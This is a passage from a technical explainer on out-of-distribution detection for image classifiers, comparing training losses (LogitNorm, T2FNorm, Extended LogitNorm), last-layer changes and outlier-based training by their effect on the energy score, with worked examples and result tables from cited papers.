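2. Among the layers with a within-class share above 20%, choose the one with the highest accuracy. If its share is close to 20%, add the next layer too.
3. Compress the output of the chosen layers, which can be very large, into a shorter vector that keeps most of the variation.
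4. Fit a Gaussian process or a density to these vectors, and use it to score new inputs.

The two measurements in the first step are proxies for the two sides of the bi-Lipschitz condition. A high within-class share indicates that the layer still distinguishes between images of the same class, and high accuracy indicates that it places similar images close together. Jimenez and Katzfuss report that a VGG-16 with this addition performed as well as a ResNet-18 trained with spectral normalisation, so the method also suits networks without residual connections.

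The 20% cutoff is a weak point, because the within-class share describes only ID images. A layer can distinguish two photographs of dogs and still confuse a fox with one of them. In the audit of eight single-domain networks, the share didn't predict how well S worked. The operator should therefore test several layers on expected OOD inputs instead of relying on the cutoff.

The new output layer also replaces S, because an earlier layer has no logits. An operator satisfied with the original classifier can keep its predictions and use the new score only to decide which inputs to set aside.

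## Choosing the loss and the last layer

Separating inputs in feature space helps S only if the logits reflect the difference. Whether they do depends largely on the training loss and the last layer. Changing either takes a few lines of code, but most changes require retraining or fine-tuning the network.

### How cross-entropy enlarges the logits

Cross-entropy keeps enlarging the logits after the network has classified every training image correctly. To see why, write the logit vector as ru, where r is its length (its norm) and u is a vector of length 1 that gives its direction. For an input with correct class y, the derivative of the loss with respect to r is

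p_1 u_1 + … + p_K u_K − u_y

The sum is a weighted average of the entries of u, so it is smaller than the largest entry. If the correct class already has the largest logit, the derivative is negative, and training can lower the loss by scaling up the logits without changing the prediction. This growth slows because the derivative approaches zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 100%, and because weight decay counteracts it.

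In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) tracked this growth in a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. The logits of SVHN house numbers grew along with those of CIFAR-10 photographs. In the trained network, the average logit norm was 12.8 for the photographs and 10.9 for the house numbers. Wei and colleagues attribute overconfident predictions on OOD images to this growth.

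The growth does less harm to S than to softmax confidence. Multiplying every logit by s has the same effect on the ranking as lowering the temperature to 1/s:

S(x) with enlarged logits = s × S_T(x) with the original logits, where T = 1/s

A network whose logits have doubled ranks inputs exactly as the original did at a temperature of one half. Low temperatures are fairly safe for S, so doubling the logits changes the ranking little.

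The real difficulty for S is that unfamiliar inputs get almost the same growth as familiar ones. In the network of Wei and colleagues, the photographs' logits were only 17% longer than those of the house numbers. A better loss has to widen that ratio, and shortening all the logits doesn't do so. When Wei and colleagues added a penalty on the norm to cross-entropy, the averages fell to 1.90 and 1.74, a difference of 9%, and the FPR95 of softmax confidence rose from 49.5% to 57.6%. (The norm penalty in NODESAFE, which helped on graphs, targets differences in norm between nodes instead.)

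### LogitNorm

LogitNorm, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, divides the logits by their own norm inside the loss:

loss = −log [exp(f_y / τ‖f‖) / (exp(f_1 / τ‖f‖) + … + exp(f_K / τ‖f‖))]

The normalised logit vector always has length 1/τ, so increasing the original vector's length does not lower the loss. Training can lower the loss only by turning the vector towards the correct class.

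The constant τ must be small. At τ = 1, the largest gap between the correct logit and nine equal wrong ones is 1.05, so the loss can't fall below 1.42 however good the features are. (Wei and colleagues give a lower limit of 0.80, but reaching it would require a logit of 1 for the correct class and −1 for all the others, which makes a vector longer than 1.) At τ = 0.04, their setting for CIFAR-10, the gap can reach 26 and the loss can get very close to zero.

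The normalisation applies only in training. At test time, the detector computes its score from the raw logits, whose norm the loss never controlled. Adding the same number to all of an input's logits leaves cross-entropy unchanged, while multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves the LogitNorm loss unchanged. Adding a number does change the LogitNorm loss. A nonzero mean uses up part of the fixed length without separating the classes, so the best solution has a mean logit of zero. With a mean of zero and a fixed direction, S rises with the norm.

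Much of what S measures in a LogitNorm network is therefore the norm of the logits, which could take any value without changing the loss. A network could give OOD inputs larger logit norms and fit the training data just as well. In the experiment, however, the OOD inputs had smaller norms, averaging 0.49 for house numbers and 1.48 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

### LogitNorm and temperature

The table gives the results of Wei and colleagues in per cent, averaged over six OOD sets and five training runs.

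| Training set and score | FPR95, cross-entropy → LogitNorm | AUROC, cross-entropy → LogitNorm |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax confidence | 49.52 → 15.65 | 91.55 → 96.91 |
| CIFAR-10, S | 26.82 → 19.14 | 93.07 → 96.09 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax confidence | 79.82 → 58.35 | 75.10 → 85.75 |
| CIFAR-100, S | 70.87 → 65.46 | 81.45 → 84.84 |

LogitNorm improved S, but it improved softmax confidence so much more that S became the worse of the two. Someone who retrains with LogitNorm should compare both scores before keeping S.

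The figures for S also depend on the temperature T, which Wei and colleagues lowered to 0.1 for the CIFAR-10 LogitNorm network and 0.01 for the CIFAR-100 one. In *T2FNorm*, Regmi, Panthi and colleagues describe the energy score as parameter-free, which suggests that they left T at 1. With the same architecture and training set as Wei and colleagues, they found that LogitNorm made S much worse, raising FPR95 from 35.3% to 54.9%. The two groups used different OOD sets, but the temperature could explain much of the disagreement.

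Suppose that one of ten classes has the highest logit, the other nine have equal logits, and the mean logit is zero. The average norms that Wei and colleagues measured then give the following scores.

| Input | Norm of the logits | S at T = 1 | S at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 1.48 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| House number | 0.49 | 2.32 | 0.47 |

At T = 1, both scores lie just above the minimum of log 10, or 2.30. The difference between them would disappear if the mean logit of the house number were 0.15 higher, whereas at T = 0.1 it would have to be 0.93 higher. LogitNorm makes the logits so small that the usual T = 1 acts like a high temperature. Setting T to the τ used in training is a reasonable starting point, since it needs no OOD data.

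The softmax probabilities need rescaling too. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was 67% for the raw outputs of the CIFAR-10 LogitNorm network and 3% for those of the cross-entropy network. After Wei and colleagues fitted a temperature to each network on held-out data, the error fell to 0.4% for LogitNorm and 0.7% for cross-entropy.

### T2FNorm

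T2FNorm normalises the features instead of the logits. In training and classification, the last layer receives h(x)/(τ‖h(x)‖), with τ = 0.1, so every feature vector has length 10. For detection, it receives h(x)/τ, which keeps the original differences in length. As before, S depends on the length of h(x) but the loss does not.

Regmi and colleagues measured the average length of the features in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10.

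| Loss | ID images | OOD images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 1.13 |
| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 2.83 |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6.01 |

One explanation for the shorter OOD features is that each ReLU unit before the last layer responds to a pattern the network has learned from the training images, and an OOD image contains fewer of those patterns. This is plausible for pictures of house numbers, but it doesn't guarantee that every OOD image has shorter features. A picture of a fox may contain most of the patterns that the network learned from dogs, and its features may be just as long as those of a dog picture.

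Dividing by τ turns the average lengths of 0.90 and 0.15 into 9 and 1.5. The logits are then large enough for S to work at T = 1, which may be why T2FNorm avoids LogitNorm's problem. The table gives the FPR95 of S in per cent, averaged over the OOD sets, for cross-entropy, LogitNorm and T2FNorm in that order.

| Network | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 37.7 / 37.0 / 17.9 | 77.6 / 72.6 / 66.6 |
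| WideResNet | 35.3 / 54.9 / 22.5 | 78.0 / 62.6 / 60.0 |
| DenseNet | 30.3 / 73.9 / 20.0 | 69.2 / 70.3 / 62.2 |

T2FNorm gave the best result in all six settings. Averaged over the three networks, it raised the AUROC of S from 92.0% to 96.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.1% to 83.6% on CIFAR-100. Classification accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points.

In a T2FNorm ablation, leaving the normalisation on during detection raised the FPR95 of softmax confidence on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 19.7% to 48.7%, close to the 53.4% of ordinary cross-entropy. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the length of the features. It is easy to leave the normalisation on by mistake, because the logits a T2FNorm classifier returns with its predictions are the normalised ones. The detector has to compute a second set without normalisation.

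### Extended LogitNorm and two kinds of collapse

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* that LogitNorm damages the features in two ways. First, the features lose dimensions. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with LogitNorm, many singular values of the feature covariance are close to zero, so the features vary in far fewer directions than after cross-entropy training. Second, the features collapse towards the origin. The paper shows this with a network that has only two features, in which the images of house numbers cluster around the origin.

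Both effects differ from an OOD input being mapped to the same features as an ID input. Losing dimensions mainly hurts scores that use the features directly. Moving OOD inputs to the origin can even help S, because the logits there are nearly equal and S is close to its minimum. This is a problem only if ID inputs also end up near the origin.

Extended LogitNorm replaces the norm of the logits with D, the average distance from the features to the decision boundaries of the predicted class. The boundary between the predicted class m and another class i is where their logits are equal, and its distance from the features is

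(f_m − f_i) / ‖w_m − w_i‖

where w_m and w_i are the two classes' rows of W. The loss is cross-entropy on the logits divided by D.

In the cat, dog and truck network from the first section, an image with features (2, 1) has logits 3, 2 and −1. The features are 0.71 from the boundary with dog and 1.49 from the boundary with truck, so D is 1.10 and the scaled logits are 2.7, 1.8 and −0.9. For an image with features (20, 10), the logits and D are both ten times as large, so the scaled logits are the same. Apart from the effect of the added constants, this loss doesn't depend on the length of the features either.

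The method has no τ to tune because the network can learn a suitable scale through W. Enlarging W enlarges the logits but not D, a distance between points in feature space. Ding and colleagues put the extra computation for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet at 9–10%, but they compare the extra computation for a whole training step with the computation for a single image. With 128 images per step, the increase is under 0.1%.

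Their theoretical argument for why the features keep more dimensions is weak. They argue that the new loss avoids collapse to a point because, with 512 features and ten classes, D is zero on a 503-dimensional subspace, while the norm in LogitNorm is zero only at the origin. But neither loss rewards a small D or a small norm, because each loss depends only on the ratio of the logits to that quantity. The measured singular values are better evidence, since they are more evenly spread under the new loss.

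Even so, it is unclear how much this extra variety affects S. Moving along those 503 dimensions either shifts all the logits together or leaves them unchanged. Plain gradient descent keeps the mean logit near zero under this loss, as it does under cross-entropy, so S barely changes along those dimensions.

The paper's closest results to S are for ReAct and SCALE, which clip or rescale the features before computing S. The table shows how their AUROC (%) changed on ResNet-18 networks when Extended LogitNorm replaced cross-entropy.

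| Training set | ReAct, near OOD | ReAct, far OOD | SCALE, near OOD | SCALE, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.1 → 92.3 | 90.4 → 96.8 | 82.6 → 92.4 | 86.5 → 96.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.8 → 78.0 | 80.4 → 85.0 | 81.0 → 78.9 | 81.4 → 84.9 |
| ImageNet-200 | 81.9 → 78.6 | 92.3 → 93.1 | 84.8 → 80.8 | 94.0 → 95.2 |

Far-OOD detection improved in every case, but near-OOD detection got worse by two to four points on the datasets other than CIFAR-10. Ding and colleagues suggest that the CIFAR-100 network, which is about 76% accurate, has too many misplaced decision boundaries for the distances to be useful. Low accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the ImageNet-200 network is 86% accurate and its near-OOD detection got even worse.

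ReAct did worse with LogitNorm than with cross-entropy, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the collapsed features. Small logits may also have contributed. On CIFAR-10, the calibration error of the raw outputs was 59% for LogitNorm and 27% for Extended LogitNorm. If that error is all underconfidence, the average confidence was about 36% and 68% respectively, so the logits must have been much more spread out with Extended LogitNorm. That wider spread alone would make a score computed at T = 1 degrade less.

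### Making the classes cluster more or less tightly

Other methods change how tightly the features of each class cluster. Feature normalisation belongs with them because Haas, Yolland and Rabus linked it to faster neural collapse and better detection. The ablation by Regmi and colleagues suggests another explanation, since feature length can improve detection whether or not the clusters get tighter.

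Harun and colleagues, who found that the energy score worked best on the most collapsed layers of a network, try to control the collapse layer by layer. Collapsed features detect OOD images well but transfer poorly to new classes, so they want loose clusters in the body of the network and tight ones near the output. They keep the body's clusters loose with this penalty:

−(average over the batch of the log distance from each image's features to the nearest other image's)

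Each feature vector is first scaled to length 1. A nearest neighbour at a distance of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the average, and one at 0.001 adds 6.9, so the penalty grows without limit as the feature vectors of two images merge. A projector follows the network's body. It is an extra block whose weights stay fixed in the symmetric arrangement that neural collapse produces. The classifier's logits and the energy score are computed from the projector's output.

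Harun and colleagues report that the combination does well at both detection and transfer. It is most useful when the same network must also be a starting point for learning new classes. The penalty spreads out the features of training images only, so it doesn't directly stop the body from giving an OOD image nearly the same features as a familiar one.

*Don't Collapse Your Features*, by contrast, reports that tighter clusters made OOD detection worse. CenterLoss penalises the distance between an image's features and the centre of its class. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4% but lowered the average AUROC over three OOD sets from 94.8% to 93.7%. The paper suggests that overly tight clusters distort the covariance used to compute Mahalanobis distances, or make it harder to detect inputs that fall between classes.

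This is weak evidence, because the comparison rests on one training run for each version. Five runs with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If the runs without it vary as much, a difference of 1.2 points is about what chance would produce. The evidence also doesn't concern S. The score used here comes from a small network that combines a Mahalanobis distance, the similarity to the nearest class centre and the softmax entropy, and the network's training data included 5,000 images of house numbers as OOD examples.

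The two findings can both be right, because they involve different scores. S benefits from tight clusters when OOD features fall between them, where S is lower. A Mahalanobis distance divides by the variance in each direction, so it relies on the small variations within classes that CenterLoss suppresses. Both networks in the CenterLoss comparison were also trained with label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the correct class with a slightly lower one. According to Harun and colleagues, label smoothing itself strengthens neural collapse, so the experiment compared tight clusters with even tighter ones.

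### FEVER-OOD's changes to the last layer

*FEVER-OOD* leaves the features alone and tries to make the last layer respond to more of their differences. It tries an extra layer and two penalties, though never both penalties at once:

- An extra linear layer shortens the feature vector before it reaches W.
- A penalty of λ/σ_min raises the smallest singular value of W.
- A penalty of λσ_max/σ_min makes the singular values more equal.

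Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested these changes only on methods that train the energy score with synthetic outliers, so the results don't show how they would affect an ordinary classifier. The table gives averages in per cent for ResNet-34 networks trained with Dream-OOD, which generates outlier images.

| Training set | Change | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | None | 50.96 | 88.06 |
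| CIFAR-100 | Penalty on σ_min | 44.33 | 89.83 |
| CIFAR-100 | Penalty on σ_max/σ_min | 48.50 | 88.94 |
| CIFAR-100 | Extra layer with 100 outputs | 42.77 | 89.98 |
| ImageNet-100 | None | 39.33 | 91.84 |
| ImageNet-100 | Penalty on σ_min | 65.25 | 86.87 |
| ImageNet-100 | Extra layer with 256 outputs | 38.87 | 92.25 |
| ImageNet-100 | Extra layer with 100 outputs and penalty on σ_min | 36.50 | 92.74 |

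The best CIFAR-100 result used no penalty. More than 80% of the CIFAR-100 improvement came from two of the five OOD sets, SVHN and LSUN, and three quarters of the smaller ImageNet-100 improvement came from Textures. For CIFAR, the paper lists the best of several penalty weights for each layer width, so those gains are probably somewhat overstated.

On ImageNet-100, where Isaac-Medina and colleagues started from a trained network, the penalty on its own was very harmful. They suggest that penalising an already trained last layer disturbs the features that had formed around it. This explanation would not apply to a newly added layer, because the features did not form around it.

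### Why an extra linear layer cannot recover lost directions

The paper says that the extra layer effectively eliminates the null space of the last layer. This is true of the last matrix, W, but not of the full map from features to logits, because W and the extra layer G act together as a single matrix, M = WG. With 512 features and 100 classes, an extra layer with 100 outputs makes W a square matrix, which need not have a null space. But G has a null space of at least 412 dimensions, so M does too. Any improvement must therefore come from a change in what the network learned.

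The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this. With VOS, a method that generates outliers in feature space, adding a layer with 96, 64 or 32 outputs and the penalty on σ_min lowered FPR95 from 33.7% to between 28% and 29%. Adding a layer with ten outputs raised FPR95 to 37.6% and cut accuracy from 94.8% to 92.0%. If the null space of the last matrix were what mattered, the ten-output layer should have done best, because it leaves that matrix with only a trivial null space when its rows are independent. The paper's best result at that width used no penalty, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it doesn't support the null-space explanation.

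The extra layer could affect training in at least two ways. First, it changes the effect of weight decay. Applied to a single matrix, weight decay penalises the squares of the singular values, so a weak direction with a singular value of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty. Splitting the matrix into two equal factors gives each a singular value of √0.1 in that direction, which raises the penalty to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. This encourages the network to drop weak directions altogether, which is the opposite of FEVER-OOD's purpose. Second, a narrower layer changes the outliers in VOS, which draws them from the space just before the last matrix. This second explanation doesn't apply to the large gain on CIFAR-100 with Dream-OOD, which generates its outliers as images.

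Training can similarly reduce the penalties without changing the logits. Doubling W and halving the output of the layer below it halves λ/σ_min but leaves every logit the same. With an extra layer of at least K outputs, the network can satisfy the other penalty just as easily, by making the singular values of W equal and adjusting G to keep M unchanged. It is therefore more reliable to multiply the two matrices and check the singular values of M.

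Raising σ_min may also affect S. In an ordinary classifier, the weakest direction of W is probably the one that moves all the logits together, which changes S but not the cross-entropy loss. Training with outliers can push their scores down along this direction. In a classifier trained only on familiar images, nothing would control how the mean logit varies on unfamiliar ones. This might explain why the penalties sometimes help networks trained with outliers, but nobody has tested it. A simple test would be to compare the mean logits of ID and OOD inputs with and without the penalty.

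### Learning from DINOv2

Yang and colleagues, who audited the eight single-domain networks, propose a way to put domain information back into the features. Their teacher-guided training, published in March 2026, has four steps:

1. Pass each training image through DINOv2, whose weights stay frozen.
2. Remove from DINOv2's features the directions that separate the training classes.
3. Train the new network with cross-entropy and, through an extra output head, to predict what remains of DINOv2's features.
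4. Discard DINOv2 and the extra head after training.

The finished network is as fast as an ordinary one. DINOv2 alone would not be enough as the detector, because it separates held-out classes poorly from familiar ones. Its FPR95 was 1% on images from other domains but 81% on held-out classes.

With ResNet-50 networks, teacher-guided training lowered the average FPR95 on images from other domains by 11.6 points for the Mahalanobis score, 12.9 points for the distance to the nearest training features, and 10.8 points for ViM, which combines the logits with the length of the features outside the main ID directions. Accuracy and the detection of held-out classes stayed the same or improved slightly. The effective rank of the features rose in 39 of 40 splits. It went from 5.2 to 12.1 for colon tissue and from 4.5 to 47.0 for yoga poses.

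These gains are all for scores that use the features, so they are no reason to expect a similar gain for S. The extra head learns from a signal with the class directions removed, but according to Yang and colleagues' theory, the last layer hardly responds to anything except those directions. The features could therefore become much richer without changing the logits. S would improve only if the extra task also moved OOD inputs away from familiar ones in the directions that W uses. Someone who chooses this method should also plan to replace S.

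### Training length and fine-tuning

Training for longer affects S by enlarging the logits, which is mostly harmless, and by tightening the clusters, which can help or hurt depending on where OOD features land. So no fixed number of epochs is best for detection.

Training length also affects how much the new losses appear to reduce accuracy. After 100 epochs, Extended LogitNorm was 0.6 points less accurate than cross-entropy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. After 200 epochs, the two were equal on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 points apart on CIFAR-100. LogitNorm gained less from the longer training, and its gap below cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 grew from 0.9 to 1.4 points.

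Fine-tuning can undo the benefit of good initial weights. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a network initialised with DINOv2's weights on single-domain data, the effective rank of its features fell during training while FPR95 tended to rise. They also cite a study by Kumar and colleagues in which fine-tuning a whole network gave results up to 7% worse on shifted data than training only a new last layer, even where it improved accuracy on familiar data. That study is about generalisation rather than out-of-distribution detection, so it supports caution about fine-tuning only indirectly.

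With a pretrained network, a sensible first step is to train only the last layer and measure S. The operator can then fine-tune the body, save a checkpoint every few epochs, and stop when accuracy gains no longer justify any loss in detection. Choosing a checkpoint this way requires OOD images that are not used in the final test.

It is also possible to fine-tune an existing network with a new loss instead of training from scratch. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 30 epochs with Extended LogitNorm. Softmax confidence then had an AUROC of 93.2% on far OOD, compared with 85.2% for the cross-entropy network. On near OOD, the AUROC was 76.9%, compared with 76.0%. The cross-entropy network appears to be a standard pretrained one, so part of the difference may come from the additional epochs. Even so, 93.2% is well above the 89.5% that Zhang and colleagues' benchmark reports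 for S on far OOD with an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Comparing the options

If you want to keep using S and can retrain a convolutional network, T2FNorm has the most direct evidence, though only on small images. In the table, the FPR95 values are averages, and accuracy changes are in percentage points.

| Choice | Effect on S | Effect on accuracy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogitNorm | On CIFAR-10, FPR95 falls from 27% to 19% at T = 0.1 but rises from 35% to 55% in a test probably run at T = 1 | Between no change and −1.4 | Moderate; three groups tested it, but the result depends on temperature |
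| T2FNorm | FPR95 falls from 35% to 20% on CIFAR-10 and from 75% to 63% on CIFAR-100 | −0.6 at worst | Moderate; three architectures with five runs each, all in one paper |
| Extended LogitNorm | Probably better on far OOD and worse on near OOD outside CIFAR-10 | −0.6 at 100 epochs, about 0 at 200 | Indirect; the results are for ReAct and SCALE |
| Controlled neural collapse | Better in more collapsed layers | Aims to improve transfer to new classes | Moderate; part of the link may reflect depth |
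| CenterLoss | Unknown | +0.3 | Weak; one run per version and a different score |
| Extra linear layer | FPR95 falls from 51% to 43% on CIFAR-100 with synthetic outliers | +0.8 on CIFAR-100, −2.9 for the narrowest layer on CIFAR-10 | Moderate for the gain, weak for the null-space explanation |
| Penalties on singular values | Small to moderate gains on CIFAR, much worse alone on ImageNet-100 | Little change | Mixed |
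| Teacher-guided training | Little reason to expect a large gain | No change or slightly better | Good for feature-based scores, weak for S |
| Longer training or fine-tuning | Can go either way | Usually better on familiar data | Weak; few direct tests with S |

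## Training the score directly with outlier examples

Cross-entropy training includes no unfamiliar inputs, so the loss does not control their scores. If some unfamiliar inputs are available, a second loss term can lower their scores directly. These training examples, called outliers, need no labels, but they should not belong to any of the classifier's classes.

### The energy-bounded loss

Liu and colleagues, who proposed the logsumexp score for networks that are already trained, also proposed a loss for fine-tuning them. It adds two penalties to cross-entropy, one for ID inputs whose energy is too high and one for outliers whose energy is too low:

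loss = cross-entropy + λ × [average over ID inputs of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² + average over outliers of max(0, m_out − E(x))²]

The weight λ is 0.1. For CIFAR-10, the margins m_in and m_out are −23 and −5. Since energy is −S, an ID input incurs no penalty if its score S is at least 23, and an outlier incurs none if its score is at most 5. The table shows the calculation for two inputs of each kind.

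| Input | S | Energy | Distance on the wrong side of the margin | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ID photograph | 25 | −25 | 0 | 0 |
| Second ID photograph | 20 | −20 | 3 | 9 |
| First outlier | 4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Second outlier | 11 | −11 | 6 | 36 |

The average penalties are 4.5 and 18, and multiplying their sum by 0.1 gives 2.25. If the network assigns probabilities of 99% and 80% to the correct classes of the two photographs, the average cross-entropy is 0.12 and the total loss is 2.37.

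The penalties need not conflict with cross-entropy, which doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit. They set the overall level of the logits, but only for the kinds of input that appear in training, and they can move the mean logit away from zero.

The loss creates a gap only if m_in is below m_out. The paper's main text lists candidates of −3, −5 and −7 for m_in and −15 to −27 for m_out, but these two ranges must be swapped. With m_in at −5 and m_out at −23, neither the CIFAR-10 photograph that scored 11.19 before fine-tuning nor the house number that scored 7.11 would receive a penalty, even if the house number were used as a training outlier. The appendix gives the best values of m_in as −23 on CIFAR-10 and −27 on CIFAR-100, with m_out at −5 for both.

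### Results in 2020

Liu and colleagues compared their loss with Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in 2018. Outlier Exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability on outliers and uses softmax confidence as the score. Both methods fine-tuned the same WideResNets for ten epochs, which took about six minutes with the energy loss. The table gives averages over six OOD sets, in per cent.

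| Training set | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | S, no outliers | 33.01 | 91.88 | 5.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 8.53 | 98.30 | 5.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy-bounded loss | 3.32 | 98.92 | 4.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | S, no outliers | 73.60 | 79.56 | 24.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 58.10 | 85.19 | 24.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy-bounded loss | 47.55 | 88.46 | 24.58 |

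Each fine-tuned result comes from a single training run, so the small differences in test error mean little. (The paper's text gives the error of the energy-trained CIFAR-10 network as 4.98%, not 4.87%.) More than half of the advantage over Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 came from the house-number images, where FPR95 fell from 66% to 29%. On the other five sets, it fell by about five points on average.

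Two of those sets also show the limits of this training. The energy-trained CIFAR-100 network still accepted 65% of the resized LSUN images and 67% of the iSUN images, while the Mahalanobis score, computed from the original network's features, accepted only 21% and 26%. The original features already contained information that distinguished these images from CIFAR-100, and training on outliers didn't bring most of it into S.

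### Replacing the withdrawn outlier set

The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Its creators later withdrew it after Birhane and Prabhu pointed out that it contained offensive images. It suited these experiments well because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are subsets of it. The outliers and the CIFAR images therefore had the same source and format, so the network had to separate them by content. Liu and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the outlier set, but other pictures of the same kinds of objects probably remained.

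No replacement has become standard. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) used OpenImages, about nine million photographs, shrunk to CIFAR size. The table compares the two outlier sets by FPR95, in per cent. Each cell gives results for softmax confidence (without outliers), Outlier Exposure and energy training, in that order. The near-OOD set is CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10 networks, and vice versa.

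| Training set | Outliers | Near OOD | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny Images | 62.9 / 26.1 / 30.0 | 48.3 / 2.0 / 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | OpenImages | 60.4 / 54.1 / 65.6 | 47.9 / 9.6 / 10.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny Images | 82.0 / 79.8 / 84.3 | 84.3 / 34.4 / 20.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | OpenImages | 80.6 / 84.6 / 92.8 | 75.5 / 47.4 / 39.5 |

Images of house numbers became much easier to detect with either outlier set. The large near-OOD gain on CIFAR-10 mostly disappeared with OpenImages, and energy training did worse there than softmax confidence without any outliers. Energy training also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.2% to 73.5%, while Outlier Exposure left it unchanged. The training schedules may explain some of this, because the energy networks had only ten epochs of fine-tuning, while the Outlier Exposure networks trained with outliers from the start.

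For CIFAR-10 with OpenImages, energy training lowered mean FPR95 from 53% to 19%, but this average over OOD sets hides a problem with near-OOD detection.

### What the trained score measures

Bitterwolf and colleagues also worked out what S becomes if training with the energy-bounded loss succeeds completely. For an input x, let p be the probability that it is ID rather than an outlier, supposing that both kinds are equally common. With the CIFAR-10 margins, the expected penalty for a score between 5 and 23 is

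p(23 − S)² + (1 − p)(S − 5)²

This is smallest when S = 23p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 18p. For any margins,

S(x) = −m_out + p(x) × (m_out − m_in)

So the ideal score is a linear function of the probability that the input is ID rather than an outlier, and it ranks inputs in the same order as a two-way classifier trained to separate ID data from the outliers.

That probability, p, is the ID density at x divided by the sum of the ID density and the outlier density. An input equally common in both sets has a p of 50% and scores 14. An input a thousand times rarer in both also scores 14, so rarity alone doesn't lower the score. If the OOD inputs the detector meets in use come from the same distribution as the outliers, this ranking is the best possible one, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The lemma doesn't guarantee this for other OOD inputs.

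Uniform noise works poorly as the outlier set, although in theory it would make the score rank inputs by their ID density alone, because the noise has the same density everywhere. Noise is so easy to recognise that the network learns little else. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a two-way classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from noise. It recognised noise perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other OOD sets was 46%, slightly worse than guessing.

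### What Outlier Exposure keeps

The ideal softmax confidence under Outlier Exposure is different. If q is the confidence that a perfect ordinary classifier would have, then with K classes it is

1/K + p × (q − 1/K)

Suppose a ten-class network is given a photograph of a fox. The fox looks nothing like the outliers, so p is 95%, and an ordinary classifier would assign a 60% probability to "dog". Outlier Exposure gives the photograph a confidence of 57.5%, compared with 95.5% for a clear photograph of a dog with the same p. The ideal energy-trained score is 22.1 for both, because it does not take the classifier's uncertainty between classes into account. This probably explains some of the near-OOD results with OpenImages, where the outliers were a poor guide and the classifier's uncertainty was still useful.

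Ignoring that doubt can also be an advantage. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the country of a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the classifier should give every country equal probability when shown a photograph of that side. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to give equal probabilities for outliers too, such as poker chips, so its score can't distinguish them from the shared side of the coin, but a score that estimates p can.

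For unknown kinds of OOD data, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend multiplying the softmax confidence by an estimate of p, which they get from an extra "background" class for outliers or from a separate output. With an energy-trained CIFAR-10 network, (S − 5)/18, clipped to between 0 and 1, would be an obvious substitute for that estimate, though they report results only for S itself.

### Outliers that teach the wrong difference

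A model can learn to separate outliers from ID images using a shortcut, such as a difference in how the images were processed. Bitterwolf and colleagues report that resizing the outliers with a different method from the ID images was enough to make a two-way classifier fail on other OOD sets, even though it separated its training images with 100% accuracy. Outliers should therefore go through exactly the same resizing, compression and normalisation as the ID data.

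*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a test that exposes such shortcuts. The outlier set is Tiny ImageNet, which also contains images of CIFAR-10 classes. The test counts any image of a CIFAR-10 class as ID, whichever dataset it comes from, so a network that has only learned to recognise CIFAR's appearance will wrongly reject images of those classes from other datasets. Outlier Exposure had an average FPR95 of 50.5% on this test, worse than the 46.0% of ordinary cross-entropy.

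Peng and colleagues use S to clean the outlier set. After 30 epochs of training on the labelled images, they compare each unlabelled image's score with those of the labelled images. They add images above the 90th percentile to the ID data under their predicted labels, treat images below the 30th percentile as outliers, and leave the rest out of training. Combined with a second round of training and a loss that pulls images of the same class together, this cleaning lowered FPR95 to 13.1%.

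The percentiles have to be chosen carefully, since FPR95 was 85% with the 60th and 10th. The method also depends on S already working reasonably well. If the network maps a fox onto the features of a dog, the fox will score highly and be added to the ID data as a dog. Training will then strengthen the confusion it should remove.

### Synthetic outliers

When no suitable outliers exist, VOS can generate them in feature space. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class during training, samples points where the density is low, and trains the score to be lower there. This takes little compute, but the sampled points have no images behind them, so they can't be used to train the body of the network on unfamiliar images. If the network maps a fox to the same features as a dog, lowering scores around the edge of the dog cluster won't detect the fox.

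Dream-OOD generates its outliers as images. It links image features to class names, samples unlikely points near each class, and uses a diffusion model to turn those points into images. Training on these images can change the features as well as the last layer, because the images pass through the whole network. Dream-OOD on its own still had an FPR95 of 51% on CIFAR-100 in the *FEVER-OOD* experiments.

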